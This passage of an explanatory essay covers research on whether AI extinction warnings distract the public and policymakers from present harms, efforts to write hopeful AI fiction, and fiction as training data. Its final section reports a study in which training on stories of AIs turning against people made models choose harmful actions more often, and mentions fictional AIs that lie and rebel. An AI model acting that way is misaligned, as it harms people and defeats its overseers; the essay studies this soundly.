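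Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about extinction raised AI's perceived capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

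| What people rated about immediate harms | Study and scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
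| How large their impact would be | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How large their impact would be | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P values matter because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of 69 tests would produce P values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjustment makes such false positives rarer.

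Six of the seven differences are positive, and only the drop of 0.42 points in the second study looks like distraction. That drop narrowly misses the threshold and didn't recur in the third study. Based on its unadjusted P value, the third study's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The two impact results average about −0.16, so a small distraction effect on this question remains possible. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the people in the second were British, and each rated only one immediate harm, while those in the third rated them all.

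Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened, which is odd, since an existential harm would be a catastrophe for all humanity. Perhaps many people don't take that outcome literally enough to rate its impact higher.

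Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend the warnings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objected in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that she had announced the result by contrasting real threats with "sci-fi doom". He pointed out that any bias she had would have been against the warnings.

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about apocalypse stories in general. The participants read news, not fiction, and nobody asked them again a month later. The control group read nothing about AI, so some of the increase in worry could have come from reading anything about AI.

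Rating scales also let people express high concern about every risk at once. Someone who has just read about extinction can rate biased software 9 out of 10, as she would have done anyway, and then spend the evening talking about extinction. Her rating wouldn't show that her attention had shifted. To detect this, researchers would have to make people choose, perhaps by asking them to divide ten dollars between two charities or pick which article to read next. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes a more careful claim than the article's title, saying that discussion of distant risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

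Some campaigners think extinction barely holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public. If they are right, warnings of extinction can't be crowding out many other concerns for most people.

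### Legislators and funders

Apocalypse stories might distract a legislature even if they don't distract voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

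Extinction can take up a larger share of officials' time without reducing the time they spend on present harms. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Its chairman then reads a frightening book about extinction and, because of it, raises the total to ten, with five about extinction. The share of hearings on present harms has fallen from all to half, but their number has risen from four to five. A critic who looks at the share and a defender who looks at the number could disagree about whether the committee has been distracted. If the chairman had instead kept the total at four and given two hearings to extinction, the number on present harms would have fallen by half.

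Government policy gives little support to the idea that fear of extinction pushed other concerns aside. Oldenburg and Papyshev say the European AI Act focuses on present harms, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute studies misuse and bias as well as loss of control. Biden's executive order covered civil rights and immigration along with the largest models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. The same article argues that a focus on immediate harms can also leave out the global South, where misinformation had done damage in countries such as Kenya before large language models arrived.

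None of this shows what governments would have done without the warnings. The European Parliament might have passed a stricter law on workplace surveillance, or lost interest in AI. Researchers could count hearings, witnesses and grants before and after a burst of warnings, such as the one in spring 2023, and compare countries where the warnings were more and less prominent. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved. Even a clear result would only show the effect of warnings in general. To attribute that effect to fiction, researchers would also have to show that the officials got the idea from a film.

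### Attempts to write different stories

The Royal Society wanted a wider range of stories about AI, from a wider range of writers. It didn't want anyone to control these stories and doubted that anyone could. In *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, the Royal Society asked why Western stories mostly show aggressive machines like the Terminator, while Japanese ones more often show a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

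The report gives two good reasons why the Terminator is hard to replace. Film companies prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and stories need conflict, so a novel about a world where nothing goes wrong is dull. Netflix and similar services might make it easier for a small, unusual film to find an audience, and one hit would encourage imitations. After the workshops, the Leverhulme Centre studied AI stories from other parts of the world.

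In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics, in fields from computing to literature, about which stories about AI were missing (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022). One said the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". The academics wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, such as farming, sorting the post or looking after old people, and about who gets a say in those uses. One, whose eyesight is too poor for driving, was eagerly waiting for self-driving cars, but had a partner who hated the idea.

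Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public, but they interviewed experts, not members of the public. Some of the experts were also too sure what a realistic story would be. One said that human-level AI was more a question for science fiction than anything people could realistically expect. Another called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", because it could do only narrow tasks. ChatGPT came out a little over two years later and could write essays, computer code and passable poems, so fiction that followed these experts' advice in 2020 would have become outdated sooner than *Colossus* did.

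The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, has also paid people to imagine better futures. Emilia Javorsky, who directs this work, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began warning about AI, all the press coverage of its work "had a Terminator in it". The institute's Worldbuilding Competition asked teams to describe an appealing world in 2045, some years after AI had matched human abilities. In one entry an AI distributes goods fairly, and in another people belong to digital nations without borders. The institute was also preparing a free course on inventing such worlds.

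The institute also worked with an organisation called Hollywood, Health & Society to support the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, for television scripts in which AI does some good. The winner of the first contest, held in 2022, is set in a near-utopian town where AI serves everyone equally, but its plot still relies on a rare murder that shakes the residents.

Nina Beguš, a researcher at Berkeley, wants to change how people study and design AI as well as what they write about it. Her book *Artificial Humanities* proposes a discipline of that name, in which scholars of literature and philosophy would work on AI alongside engineers. She thinks fiction should consider machines for what they are instead of treating them as imitation people. In a separate 2024 study, she gave people and language models the same prompts about someone who makes an artificial human and a person who falls in love with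 it. The models' 80 stories were more progressive about gender than the 250 by people, but less imaginative. The study shows how thoroughly both people and models have absorbed an old plot, but it doesn't show how a new one would affect readers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these projects changed people's minds. Bingaman and colleagues' experiment suggests that hopeful stories might raise support for AI for at least a few minutes. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT found a related effect when they had 310 people talk to a chatbot about mental health. They told some that the program was caring, some that it was manipulative and the rest that it had no motives. People who expected a caring program trusted it more, though the description hadn't changed the program. A Scientific American article takes this as a sign that fiction could lead people to expect the worst from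 AI and, as a result, to get it. But the participants heard a short description just before the chat, which is closer to priming than to watching a television series.

More trust isn't always an improvement, either. A viewer who has learned from a hopeful series to trust an AI program is worse off if that program is manipulative. A better test of these projects would be whether audiences learn to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones.

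### Stories as training data

Stories might also influence AI directly, because companies train language models on text that includes such stories. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019) suggested that more varied stories could feed into "the language and data" behind AI systems. A model that learns to predict text about AI will learn that fictional AIs often lie and rebel, and it might behave the same way when given the role of an AI. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. In test scenarios, adding documents about AIs that turn against people made the models choose harmful actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove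 them. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers added artificial documents rather than novels.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stories about AI rebellions could shape what models expect of their own behaviour and so lead them to rebel, though he offered this as one of several possible causes. In the constitution it published for its Claude models that month, Anthropic tells Claude that it can be different from the AIs in stories. Neither document measures how much fiction matters. The training text also contains news, forum arguments and safety researchers' descriptions of how an AI might deceive its makers, so the effect of fiction would be hard to isolate. A company could try deleting all of this material, but the model might then be worse at recognising deception in other AIs. The drop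 to 9 per cent came from adding good examples, which is some encouragement for people who write hopeful scripts, though it is unclear whether a few scripts can make any difference among trillions of words.
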